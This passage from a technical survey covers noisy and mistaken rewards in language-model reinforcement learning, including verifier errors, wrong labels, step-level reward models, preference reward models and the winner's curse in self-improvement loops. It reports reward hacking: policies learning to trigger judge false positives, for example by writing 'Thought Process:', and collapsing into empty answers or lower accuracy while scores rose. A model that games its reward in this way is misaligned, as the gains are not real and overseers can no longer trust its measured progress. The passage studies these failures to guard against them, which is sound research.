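| 16 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 33.2% | 33.8% |
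| 32 | 35.2% | 28.7% | 34.4% | 35.0% |

The gap between clean and uncorrected rewards narrows from 9.3 points to 8.0 and then 6.5. Cai and colleagues conclude that more rollouts reduce sampling noise but not the distortion of the reward. That is true of a measured benefit. For the gradient, a constant factor c is a weaker distortion, and training may have stopped after one pass through the data before the model with uncorrected rewards, which learns more slowly, could catch up.

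Some of the damage must have another cause, because shrinking the gradient cannot by itself make a model worse than it was before training. In a separate sweep, the model scored 20.3% before training, and after uncorrected training it scored 20.4% at c = 0.70, 17.2% at c = 0.55 and 14.5% at c = 0.40. Uncorrected noise also lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test largely unrelated to the training task. This looks like unstable training, which a different way of computing advantages might fix even if ρ1 is unknown.

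With real verifier errors, the gains were smaller. The experimenters estimated ρ1 by having a small language model re-check a random tenth of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Forward correction then raised the average from 31.6% to 33.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 41.1% to 43.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Re-checking without the correction gave 30.1% and 39.3%, slightly below the rule-based checker alone.

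### The threshold at chance level

If c is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training should go backwards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for GRPO. They call c Youden's index, after a measure from medical testing, and write it J. A right answer's expected advantage exceeds a wrong one's by c/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If w is the model's probability of a wrong answer to a prompt and η the learning rate, then in the simplest version of their model

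dw/dt = −η × (c/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

Everything on the right except c is positive, so the sign of c determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if c > 0, take over if c < 0, and drift without direction if c = 0.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for two epochs (passes through the data), flipping each unit-test result independently at fixed rates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

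| c | ρ0 | ρ1 | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The threshold matches the theory's prediction, and the collapse just below it is dramatic. The theory also predicts that for any positive c, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up ("rate, not fate"). The experiment doesn't settle this, because every noisy run was still behind the noise-free one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on the limit. With a KL penalty, even the theory predicts that noise changes the end point. The penalty pulls the model toward its starting policy, and noise weakens the reward that pulls it away, so the model settles closer to where it started.

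The two rows at c = 0.3 show false positives doing more harm than false negatives, since the run without false negatives did worse. Rad and colleagues take this as support for a result about late training, but that result, in which errors die out faster when there are no false negatives, predicts the opposite. The standard deviation in the formula is a better explanation. On a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time, most observed rewards are 0 in the run with false negatives and 1 in the run without them. With groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation makes the expected gradient about 1.25 times as large in the run with false negatives.

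### The dispute over robustness

Two papers from the spring of 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about noisy rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, March 2026) argues that earlier reports of robustness relied on noisy data contaminated with correct labels. One earlier study had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on supposedly wrong labels, taken from the model's own failed answers, and lost less than five points. Zhu and Kang re-checked those labels with stronger models and by hand, and found 16.4% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some labels were the reference answer in another form.

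After they removed these, models trained on the remaining 12,769 wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than models trained on clean labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. They did no better than models rewarded only for putting their answer in a box. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%, the gap from clean labels grew steadily from 1.5 points to 9.8.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (April 2026) reported robustness to moderate label noise in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. In training sets that usually had 2,048 problems, they replaced some of the labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels replaced, most combinations of model and subject stayed close to their results with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with 70% replaced, but Llama models on those subjects, and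 Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once 50% or more were replaced.

The two teams used nearly the same kind of noise, and both used Qwen models for mathematics, so their findings should be compatible, and they mostly are. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is described as "measurable" in one paper and might count as "close to clean" in the other. The "gains" at 70% noise are relative to the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang compare their results with clean training. Even their model trained only on wrong labels beat the untrained one with a single attempt per problem, though it solved fewer problems with several attempts. The April results might also look better because a model's most common "wrong" answer is quite likely to be a right answer in an unexpected form, and any such labels would make the true noise lower than the stated rate.

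Unlike a random flip, a wrong label makes the verifier reject every right answer to that prompt, so ρ1 is 1, and accept the wrong answers that match the label. If half of the model's wrong answers match, c is −0.5 and training on the prompt pushes the model towards wrong answers. As a very rough approximation, suppose that the effects of training on different prompts average out. With a share γ of such labels, the average c is then (1 − γ) − 0.5γ = 1 − 1.5γ, which stays positive until two thirds of the labels are wrong. A majority of correct labels can therefore outweigh a minority of wrong ones, but the wrong ones still do harm. Zhu and Kang found that the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on clean ones, since the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give.

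A correction based on average error rates should help little, because it does not identify which labels are wrong. At 50% noise, Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rate, and it did not consistently improve on GRPO.

Random flips do less harm, especially when they hit a whole group at once. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results of every rollout for a prompt. This negates each advantage in the group, so at a flip rate f the expected advantage is 1 − 2f times the clean one. Flipping each rollout separately gives the same expected reward but adds more noise. At a rate of 10%, a group of eight wrong answers contains at least one false success 57% of the time, and standardising turns a single false success into a large advantage. Flipping the whole group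 keeps its rewards equal, so it produces no gradient. At this rate, whole-group flips lowered the best validation score by about one point, and single-rollout flips lowered it by almost four.

| Study | Errors | Training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole groups flipped, redrawn each time | Python, Qwen3-8B | Within 1 point of clean up to 20%, 2 points at 30% |
| Rad and colleagues | Single rollouts flipped | Python, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2 points lower at c = 0.7 |
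| Rahman and colleagues | Model's commonest wrong answer as label | Mathematics, science and graphs; Qwen and Llama | Mostly near clean up to 30%, then depends on the model |
| Zhu and Kang | Model's own wrong answers as labels, re-checked | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 points lower at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |

Plesner and colleagues used 90 validation problems to measure the effect of 20% noise, and their 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They also redrew the flips each time a prompt came up, so these errors average out over a long run. But a wrong label in a dataset stays the same on every pass, so sampling more rollouts doesn't average it out.

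How many wrong labels a model can tolerate seems to depend on what it learned before reinforcement learning. In the mathematics runs of Rahman and colleagues, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast on corrupted labels as on clean ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Llama also often gave right answers that its written reasoning did not support. The team then trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After both steps, the model could improve even with 70% of its labels wrong, which neither step alone was enough to match.

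The most useful evidence for practice probably comes from errors that people really made. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Training on the corrected examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher across five base models of 32 to 685 billion parameters.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

Average error rates are also a poor measure of mistakes that depend on how an answer is written. Suppose a model is right half the time, and 1% of its responses open with a phrase that makes an otherwise accurate judge accept any answer. The overall false positive rate is 1%. But responses with the phrase always get a reward of 1, while the others average 0.5, so training makes the phrase more common and the false positive rate rises. More rollouts per prompt make the phrase more likely to appear and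 be rewarded.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a policy can learn to exploit a verifier's errors matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. In a controlled experiment they describe, training with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced first-attempt accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A version that accepted such answers only half the time did not cause this drop, because the word then brought too little advantage. A policy has also exploited an ordinary language-model judge that tended to approve responses that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

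The formula for c assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is right, so it does not cover these cases. Cai and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, the gradient has an extra term, which is the covariance between the verifier's errors and ∇log π among responses that are all right or all wrong. Sampling more rollouts gives a more precise estimate of this term but does not remove it.

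Thinking can itself cause a judge to make errors if the written reasoning makes wrong answers more convincing. A model that can choose whether to think will then learn to think more, and the problem will not be visible in its measured success rate.

### Labels for single reasoning steps

A step-level reward model, often called a process reward model, predicts how good each step of a thought is. Human labels for steps are expensive, so developers often sample n continuations after each step instead, much as Yue and colleagues did. The label can be the fraction of continuations that succeed, or it can be 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise.

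If continuations succeed with probability p, the mean label averages p, and its standard error at p = 0.1 and n = 8 is 0.11. The any-success label averages 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which behaves very differently:

| Success rate after the step | Passes with 8 continuations | Passes with 64 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 100% |

The any-success label passes a step if at least one sampled continuation succeeds. A step after which the model nearly always fails therefore passes more than half the time with eight continuations, and almost always with 64. Sampling more makes the label a worse estimate of p, the probability that a continuation succeeds, because the label approaches 1 whenever p is above zero. The label also barely distinguishes a step with a 50% success rate from one with 90%. A model fitted by squared error or cross-entropy to mean labels,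 which record the fraction of continuations that succeed, converges on p given enough similar steps, even though each label is noisy.

The argument for the any-success label is that a step's success rate, p, doesn't measure whether the step is correct. A correct first step in a very hard problem may lead to a correct answer in only 5% of continuations. The mean label would score that step near zero, whereas the any-success label, with eight continuations, would pass it 34% of the time. But the any-success label would also pass a wrong step 83% of the time if the model corrects the error in one continuation out of five. Both labels depend on which model generates the continuations, so neither would show whether a step is correct even with unlimited sampling.

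*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) analyses this noise and finds that the labelling model, because of its limited ability, underestimates some steps and overestimates others. It uses the labelling model's confidence to filter and soften the labels, then trains the step model in a way that tolerates the remaining mistakes. With labels from a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this took about 6% of the computation of ordinary sampled labels and raised the F1 score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, from 19.9 to 59.1. Noise-aware learning, a related 2026 method, has a language model look for places where a continuation corrects an earlier mistake, so that the mistaken step doesn't get credit for the recovery. The step model then uses its own confidence to revise doubtful labels over several rounds of training. This also made the step model much better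 at telling right steps from wrong ones. Both methods add information that more continuations from the same model would not supply.

A fitted step model then keeps any remaining errors and applies them to every rollout. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on such a model's scores, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% while the scores rose. In another case, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the policy's responses were rephrased, so a good part of the gain had come from wording.

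### Reward models fitted to preferences

Where no program can check an answer, developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a reward model to the choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(y) is the reward of answer y, then

P(y preferred to y′) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R(y) − R(y′))))

A reward gap of 0.5 means that people prefer the higher-reward answer 62% of the time. Fitting finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, because they depend only on differences in reward. If one answer uses reasoning and the other is direct, the gap is the benefit of reasoning in the units of this model.

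When n people compare the same two answers and a share s prefers the first, the estimated gap is log(s/(1 − s)). Its standard error is about 1/√(n s(1 − s)). For a true gap of 0.5 this is 0.21 with 100 comparisons and 0.10 with 400, so halving the error takes four times the data, as it does for success rates. Large gaps are harder to measure than small ones. With a gap of 3, 95% of people prefer the first answer, and the standard error with 100 comparisons is 0.47.

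A real reward model shares what it learns across many answers, so its error depends on which comparisons the data contain. Suppose raters have compared answer A with answer B 996 times and B with C only four times, and the true rewards are 0.5 for A and 0 for B and C. The standard error is 0.065 for the gap between A and B, and about 1 for the gap between B and C. Averaged over the 1,000 comparisons, the typical error is only 0.09, even though the data contain very little information about C.

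A policy that picks the answer with the highest fitted reward can do badly here. C is no better than B, but by chance it wins at least three of its four comparisons 31% of the time. Three wins out of four give an estimated gap of log 3 = 1.10, more than twice the true reward of A, so the policy picks C and loses 0.5 in true reward. Another 100,000 comparisons of A with B would not change this probability. More rollouts from the policy would not help either, since the reward model would give C the same inflated score each time.

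A pessimistic policy ranks answers by their lowest plausible reward given the data. The lower end of A's 95% interval is 0.37 above B. Even if C wins all four of its comparisons, its true win rate could be as low as 40%, which puts the lower end of its interval 0.42 below B. The pessimistic policy therefore picks A.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove the general result for rewards that are linear in known features of an answer. The plain fit converges as comparisons accumulate, if the error is weighted by how well the data cover each direction in feature space. But a policy trained on that fit can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, in examples much like the one above. The guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires the data to cover the best answers reasonably well, though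 not all the bad ones, so pessimism would have missed C if C had really been the best answer.

Average accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to how a reward model will behave during reinforcement learning, because those comparisons usually come from the same well-covered region as the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly only by mistake, and a KL budget limits how far it can move. If raters mostly compared short answers, long chains of thought are a likely place for such mistakes, and the cheapest improvement is to collect a few hundred comparisons of the responses the policy has started to write.

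## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

Methods for training and improving language models often score several candidates, such as thoughts, prompts or saved versions of a model, and favour the one with the highest score. Even if every score is unbiased, the winner's score is too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to win when random error raises its score.

### The optimizer's curse

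Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. The proof takes one line. Let candidate k have true value μ_k and score V_k, with E[V_k] = μ_k. Write w for the candidate that wins and b for the one that is truly best. Since the winner scores at least as high as b,

E[V_w] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_w]

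The winner's average score is at least as high as its average true value. It is strictly higher if another candidate has any chance of outscoring the one with the highest true value. This holds for any distribution of errors, even if the errors are correlated.

With three equally good candidates and errors of standard deviation 1, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 candidates the figure is about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes. The overestimate shrinks when the true values differ. For three candidates whose true values are evenly spaced, Smith and Winkler's *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) gives these figures, which replaced lower ones in the original paper:

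| Spacing of true values | Average overestimate | Best candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An inflated score and a bad choice are different problems. The overestimate V_w − μ_w is the sum of V_w − μ_b, the amount by which the winning score exceeds the best true value, and μ_b − μ_w, the regret from not picking the best candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that regret depends only on which candidate wins. Lowering every score by the same amount can therefore improve the forecast of the winner's value without changing which candidate is chosen.

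### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose that the true gains of the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_true, and that each score adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ_error. For normal variables, the best prediction of the true gain G from the score S is a straight line with slope Cov(G, S)/Var(S), so

E[G | S] = h²S, where h² = σ_true²/(σ_true² + σ_error²)

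The other candidates' scores contain no further information about G, so the formula still holds for the winner, and only the fraction h² of its measured gain is real. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

The highest of m standard normal draws averages κ_m, which is 1.03 for m = 4 and 1.77 for m = 16. The measured gain of the best-scoring candidate therefore averages κ_m√(σ_true² + σ_error²), and its true gain averages h² times that.

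Suppose 16 candidates have true gains with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each gain is measured with a standard error of 0.25, which is what eight rollouts in each mode give when success rates are near 50%. The scores then have a standard deviation of √0.065 = 0.255, and the winner's measured gain averages 1.77 × 0.255 = 0.45. Its true gain averages only 0.017, because h², the share of the variance in scores that comes from true gains, is 0.0025/0.065 = 0.038. The score therefore overestimates the winner's gain by 0.433 on average. Regret accounts for 0.071 of this, since the best of the 16 candidates has an average true gain of 0.088.

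With sixteen times as many rollouts, one could test more candidates or test the same ones more accurately:

| Candidates | Rollouts per mode | Measured gain of winner | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.017 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.72 | 0.028 |
| 16 | 128 | 0.14 | 0.055 |

The last two rows cost the same. Accurate testing finds twice the real gain, although its winner looks far less impressive.

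If the scores of m candidates have normal errors of standard deviation s, the best score is too high by at most s√(2 ln m) on average. This holds whatever the true gains are, so their spread need not be known. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) applies this bound to a search over harnesses, the software that surrounds a model. With 10 to 30 candidates and one rollout per score, the bound was 0.05 to 0.06. Averaging four rollouts per score halves the bound.

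### Fresh and stored errors in training

Reinforcement learning selects gradually, by making high-scoring thoughts more probable. Whether it suffers from the same curse depends on whether the errors in the scores are fresh or stored. A fresh error is redrawn each time training scores a thought, while a stored error, such as one in a cached success rate, a set of labels or a fitted reward model, stays fixed.

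Suppose first that the score is r(z) + ε, where the fresh error ε averages zero for every thought z. Then

E[(r + ε)∇log π(z | x)] = ∇E[r] + E[E(ε | z)∇log π(z | x)] = ∇E[r]

The error does not change the expected gradient, because a thought scored too high in one batch may be scored too low in the next, and these errors average out to zero. The error only adds noise, raising the total variance of one rollout's gradient by E[ε²|∇log π|²].

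Now suppose that the error is a fixed function e(z). The same algebra gives

E[(r + e)∇log π(z | x)] = ∇(E[r] + E[e])

The error e is now part of the reward, so training raises both the true benefit and e. Other data might have given a different e, but that makes no difference here because every update uses the same one.

A small update that multiplies each thought's probability by 1 + η(score − mean score) changes the average of any quantity by η times its covariance with the score. If the stored errors are unrelated to the true rewards, the average true reward rises by ησ_true² and the average stored score by η(σ_true² + σ_error²), so a fraction h² of the measured improvement is real. With the standard deviations of the example, a rise of 0.10 in the stored score early in training would include a real gain of only 0.004. If the errors are instead drawn afresh when the updated policy is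 re-scored, the measured gain is ησ_true² on average, all of it real.

An error that averages zero over all thoughts does not necessarily drop out. A language-model judge may sample a new verdict each time, but if it accepts a certain wrong answer 70% of the time, that tendency is a stored error, and only the variation around 70% is fresh.

An error shared by all responses to a prompt acts as a baseline and is harmless unless it affects the choice between thinking and answering directly. Suppose both modes succeed half the time on each prompt, and training compares thinking with a cached success rate from eight direct answers. On 36% of prompts, at most three of those eight answers are correct. Thinking then appears to raise the success rate by at least 0.125 on every pass through the data, and a model that chooses when to think can learn to think on those prompts. Sampling eight new direct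 answers on each pass would let the errors cancel over time.

How much of a stored error a model learns also depends on repetition. In a single pass over many prompts, unrelated errors largely cancel in the shared parameters, but the model can still learn a pattern that recurs across prompts. Repeated passes let it memorise the unrelated errors too, as happened when Turtel and colleagues repeated forecasting questions.

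Experiments with noisy rewards fit this distinction. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards of whole groups at a rate of 10%, redrawing the flips each time, performance fell by only about one point. They also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges, whose mistakes can persist. Qwen3-8B's best validation reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. The judges' error rates also differed from 10%, and each judge had only one run, so persistence may not explain the whole gap. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, unit tests that let wrong programs through inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy differed by 0.20.

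Wrong labels that stay fixed can also change how a model reasons. Zhu and Kang found that responses averaged 932 tokens when every label was wrong, compared with 1,343 when the labels were clean.

### How early luck can persist

The proof for fresh errors is about the expected update at the current policy. A real run makes a finite number of updates, and each one changes which thoughts the model samples next.

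Suppose two thoughts are equally likely to be sampled at first, and each succeeds half the time. Every update tries both once and doubles the odds of the one that scores higher, unless they tie. After 40 updates, one thought has a probability above 90% in 43% of runs, although neither is better. Averaged over many runs, each thought still has a probability of one half.

Smaller steps reduce this drift. Raising the odds by 10% instead of doubling them, over about seven times as many updates, moves the policy just as far towards a thought that really is better, but lowers the share of runs with such a lopsided result from 43% to 5%. This happens because learning grows in proportion to the step size times the number of updates, while the variance from luck grows with the number of updates times the square of the step size.

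Ordinary training makes the effects of early luck harder to undo because it samples unlikely thoughts less often. For two thoughts, the expected gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better one. If bad luck has reduced p to 1%, the expected gradient that raises it is about 25 times smaller than at 50%.

Luck can also determine whether a policy discovers a stored error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained on mathematics against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into giving empty answers. The collapsed runs settled on these outputs within about 170 steps. The runs used different random seeds, so a single successful run would have been weak evidence that the judge was safe to train against.

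### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The curse is easiest to measure when the system being improved is a short text. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions without changing any parameters. In each generation, the model gets its current instruction and four mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a selection set of n questions, normally the same ones every generation, and keeps the best version if it beats the current instruction. Another 600 questions, which the loop never uses, measure the real gain.

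Most rewrites made the instruction worse, and after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one. In an analysis with 16 selection questions, the winner's real lead over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. The formula for h² that assumes normally distributed effects predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. It somewhat overestimated the fraction when a few rewrites were disastrous, because the true effects were then far from normal.

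For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each setting with eight seeds for 20 generations. TREC asks for the type of a question, and Banking77 for the intent of a bank customer's message. The table compares selection sets of 16 and 256 questions, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 | Real gain, 256 | Final score above held-out accuracy, 16 | Same, 256 |
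|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

A larger selection set made the scores much more accurate in every setting, but it clearly raised the real gain only on TREC. On Banking77, the model's candidates offered little improvement, so measuring them more accurately could not help much.

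GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, had the same problem. When it started from an already strong prompt and used 16 validation questions, its apparent improvement was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively.

Reusing the questions has a second effect, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. The error in a measured gain is the error in the new instruction's score minus the error in the current one's. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but scores 74% on the selection set through luck. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% will usually lose to it, unless the rewrite shares some of that luck. In the main study, the current instruction was overrated by 13.6 points in the second half of the runs with 16 questions.

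Lock-in can be useful when most proposals are harmful, because it makes every proposal harder to accept. In a small trial with three seeds, drawing new questions for every generation raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33 and lowered the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4. If every proposal is slightly harmful, a loop that draws new questions each generation gets steadily worse, even though every change it accepts appears to be an improvement.

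### What stricter acceptance costs

Accepting every proposal that shows a measured gain is a poor rule when proposals usually do harm. A proposal that lowers accuracy by one standard error still passes 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

A better threshold follows from h². If true gains average μ instead of zero, the expected true gain of a candidate with score S is μ + h²(S − μ). This is positive only if

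S > −μ × σ_error²/σ_true²

If proposals lower the success rate by 0.02 on average and the standard deviations are those used earlier, the threshold is 0.02 × 25 = 0.50. The best of 16 would score 0.43 on average, so it should usually be rejected despite its apparently large gain. With 128 rollouts per mode, the threshold falls to 0.03.

Hu and Tang compared four rules. McNemar's test accepts a change only if the new version wins significantly more often on the questions where the two versions differ. Select-then-confirm picks the winner on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The Bayes rule uses the formula above, adjusted for correlated errors, with μ and σ_true estimated from a pilot run. The table gives results with 16 questions, in percentage points. The last two columns average the four settings of the main study.

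| Rule | Real gain per decision, new questions | Real gain of a whole run | Final score above held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measured gain | −0.47 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| McNemar's test, 5% level | +0.06 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Bayes rule | +0.28 | 5.0 | 15.9 |

Every stricter rule made better single decisions, but none improved complete runs. McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, compared with 69 under the simplest rule, so it missed the large early gains on TREC. The other two rules may not have helped because of lock-in, where an overrated current instruction already works like a strict threshold. Their deficits of about two points could be due to chance. The Bayes rule also needs a pilot with a large evaluation set. When the pilot came from another task, the rule did no better on single decisions than McNemar's test.

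Accepting any gain on 256 questions gave an average real gain of 11.8 points, more than any rule achieved with 16 questions. It required sixteen times as many evaluations, and nearly all of the extra gain came from TREC.

Gains that pass a strict rule are also overestimated. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) explains that this exaggeration is worst when a test has little power. If the true benefit is 0.10 and it is measured with eight rollouts in each mode, an estimate has to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, so every accepted estimate is at least about 4.8 times the true benefit. With 385 rollouts in each mode, the accepted estimates average 0.11.

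### Shrinking the score or measuring again

Multiplying a winner's lead by h² requires no extra rollouts. *SAGE* (2026), a method for optimising prompts, applies this correction to the changes it adopts. The true effects of its candidates had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88%, while the average standard error was 3.05%. At that standard error, h² is 0.28. The average effect was 1.02%, so a change with a measured gain of 6% would have an expected true gain of 1.02 + 0.28 × 4.98 = 2.4%.

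Shrinking the scores leaves the ranking unchanged if all candidates have the same standard error, but it can improve the choice when some candidates have more rollouts than others. If true gains have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a candidate that scores 0.30 from eight rollouts per mode has an expected gain of 0.012, while one that scores 0.10 from 385 rollouts per mode has an expected gain of 0.066. Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by these adjusted values.

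The adjustment is only as accurate as the assumed spread of true gains and errors. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, shrinkage reduced the average overstatement of the reported gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. But the bias in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, because reusing the questions gave all candidates some shared error that h² does not account for.

Scoring the winner again on new samples removes this bias without any assumptions about the spread. Hu and Tang tested the first and current instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. This retest removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, while shrinkage reduced it to 10.7. The real gain averaged 6.2 points, so even with this check, it was often unclear whether a particular loop had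 made progress.

Small gains take many rollouts to confirm. In the earlier example, distinguishing the real gain of 0.017 from zero with 80% power would take about 13,000 rollouts in each mode. The new samples also must not be used in later choices between candidates. If a developer re-scores four finalists and picks the highest, its new score is inflated too, though by less.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* re-scores the current version in its loop after each accepted change, which also stops luck in the earlier score from affecting the next comparison. The trial with new questions in every generation suggests that re-scoring works best when the loop also has a sensible threshold.

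### When splitting the sample is not enough

Another common remedy is to fit one model to half of the data, use it to choose a policy, and evaluate the policy with a second model fitted to the other half. The two halves have independent sampling noise, so luck in the first does not inflate the score in the second. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the evaluation can still be far too optimistic, because two models of the same kind can make the same mistakes.

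Their simplest example has no noise. A version for thoughts could have the reward rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the length of a thought goes from zero to 99% of the limit, then fall back to 0 at the limit. Someone measures rewards for lengths spread evenly over the range and fits a straight line through the origin.

With unlimited data, the best-fitting line predicts a reward of 0.995 at the limit. Its mean squared error is only 0.0033, because it is badly wrong in just the last hundredth of the range. But the line's prediction is highest at the limit, so a policy that follows it chooses the maximum length and gets a reward of 0. A line fitted to the other half of the data would be identical, so it would confirm the prediction of 0.995.

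In general, if R(x, a) is the second model's prediction minus the true average reward, the bias of the evaluation is the average of R over the actions the new policy chooses. Splitting the data makes the random part of R independent of that policy, but it does not remove the part due to the model's form, which is the same in both halves. The policy has already moved towards actions where that part is positive.

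A model that can represent the truth exactly can still fail in this way if the fitting procedure shrinks uncertain coefficients towards zero, as most do to avoid overfitting. Suppose a person's outcome depends on one characteristic and not on the treatment, but nearly everyone in the data received the same treatment. The data then cannot show whether the characteristic matters by itself or only in combination with that treatment. Ridge regression, a standard method of shrinkage, splits the effect equally between the two explanations. The fitted model therefore predicts a nonexistent benefit from matching people to treatments, and so does a model fitted to new data of the same kind.

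Bastani and colleagues ran a realistic simulation of assigning refugees to 43 American locations, in which no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. Models trained on 33,000 past cases nevertheless predicted gains of around 60%, similar to the gains of 22% to 75% reported in published work on real data. Retraining on resampled data reduced the false gain for some types of model, but not for a penalised linear one. The real assignment policies may still work, but this kind of evaluation would predict success whether or not they did. Of 55 papers that the team examined in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

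They consider inverse probability weighting the most reliable alternative. It uses only past cases in which the actual assignment matched the proposed one, and gives more weight to matches that were unlikely. This is unbiased if the original assignment probabilities are known, but with 43 locations there were too few matches for a precise estimate.

Language-model developers can sample responses directly from the new policy, so they do not need past cases that happen to match its choices. Measuring the true reward is the expensive part. If a reliable check finds that 60% of 400 new responses are right, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, however the policy was chosen. Scoring the same responses with a second reward model would cost much less, but if both models were trained on the same kind of comparisons, the second may repeat the errors that training has exploited.

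## How far an estimated reward can be optimised

Training against a score with stored errors raises the average error of the policy's responses along with their true reward. A KL budget limits the rise in error, because a policy that must stay close to its starting point cannot put all its probability on the few responses with the largest errors. How far the error can rise depends on the size of the budget and on how common very large errors are.

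### What a policy can gain from errors

Let the stored score of a response y be r(y) + e(y), where r is the true reward and e is a fixed error that averages zero under the starting policy π₀. Assume that e is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The exact condition is that for every number t,

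ln E₀[exp(te)] ≤ t²σ²/2

where E₀ is the average under π₀. The proof uses one inequality, which holds for any function f and any policy π:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln E₀[exp(f)]

The right side minus the left is itself a KL divergence, from π to the policy proportional to π₀ exp(f), so it cannot be negative. Setting f = te, replacing the divergence by its limit K and dividing by t gives

E_π[e] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

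The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals

E_π[e] ≤ σ√(2K)

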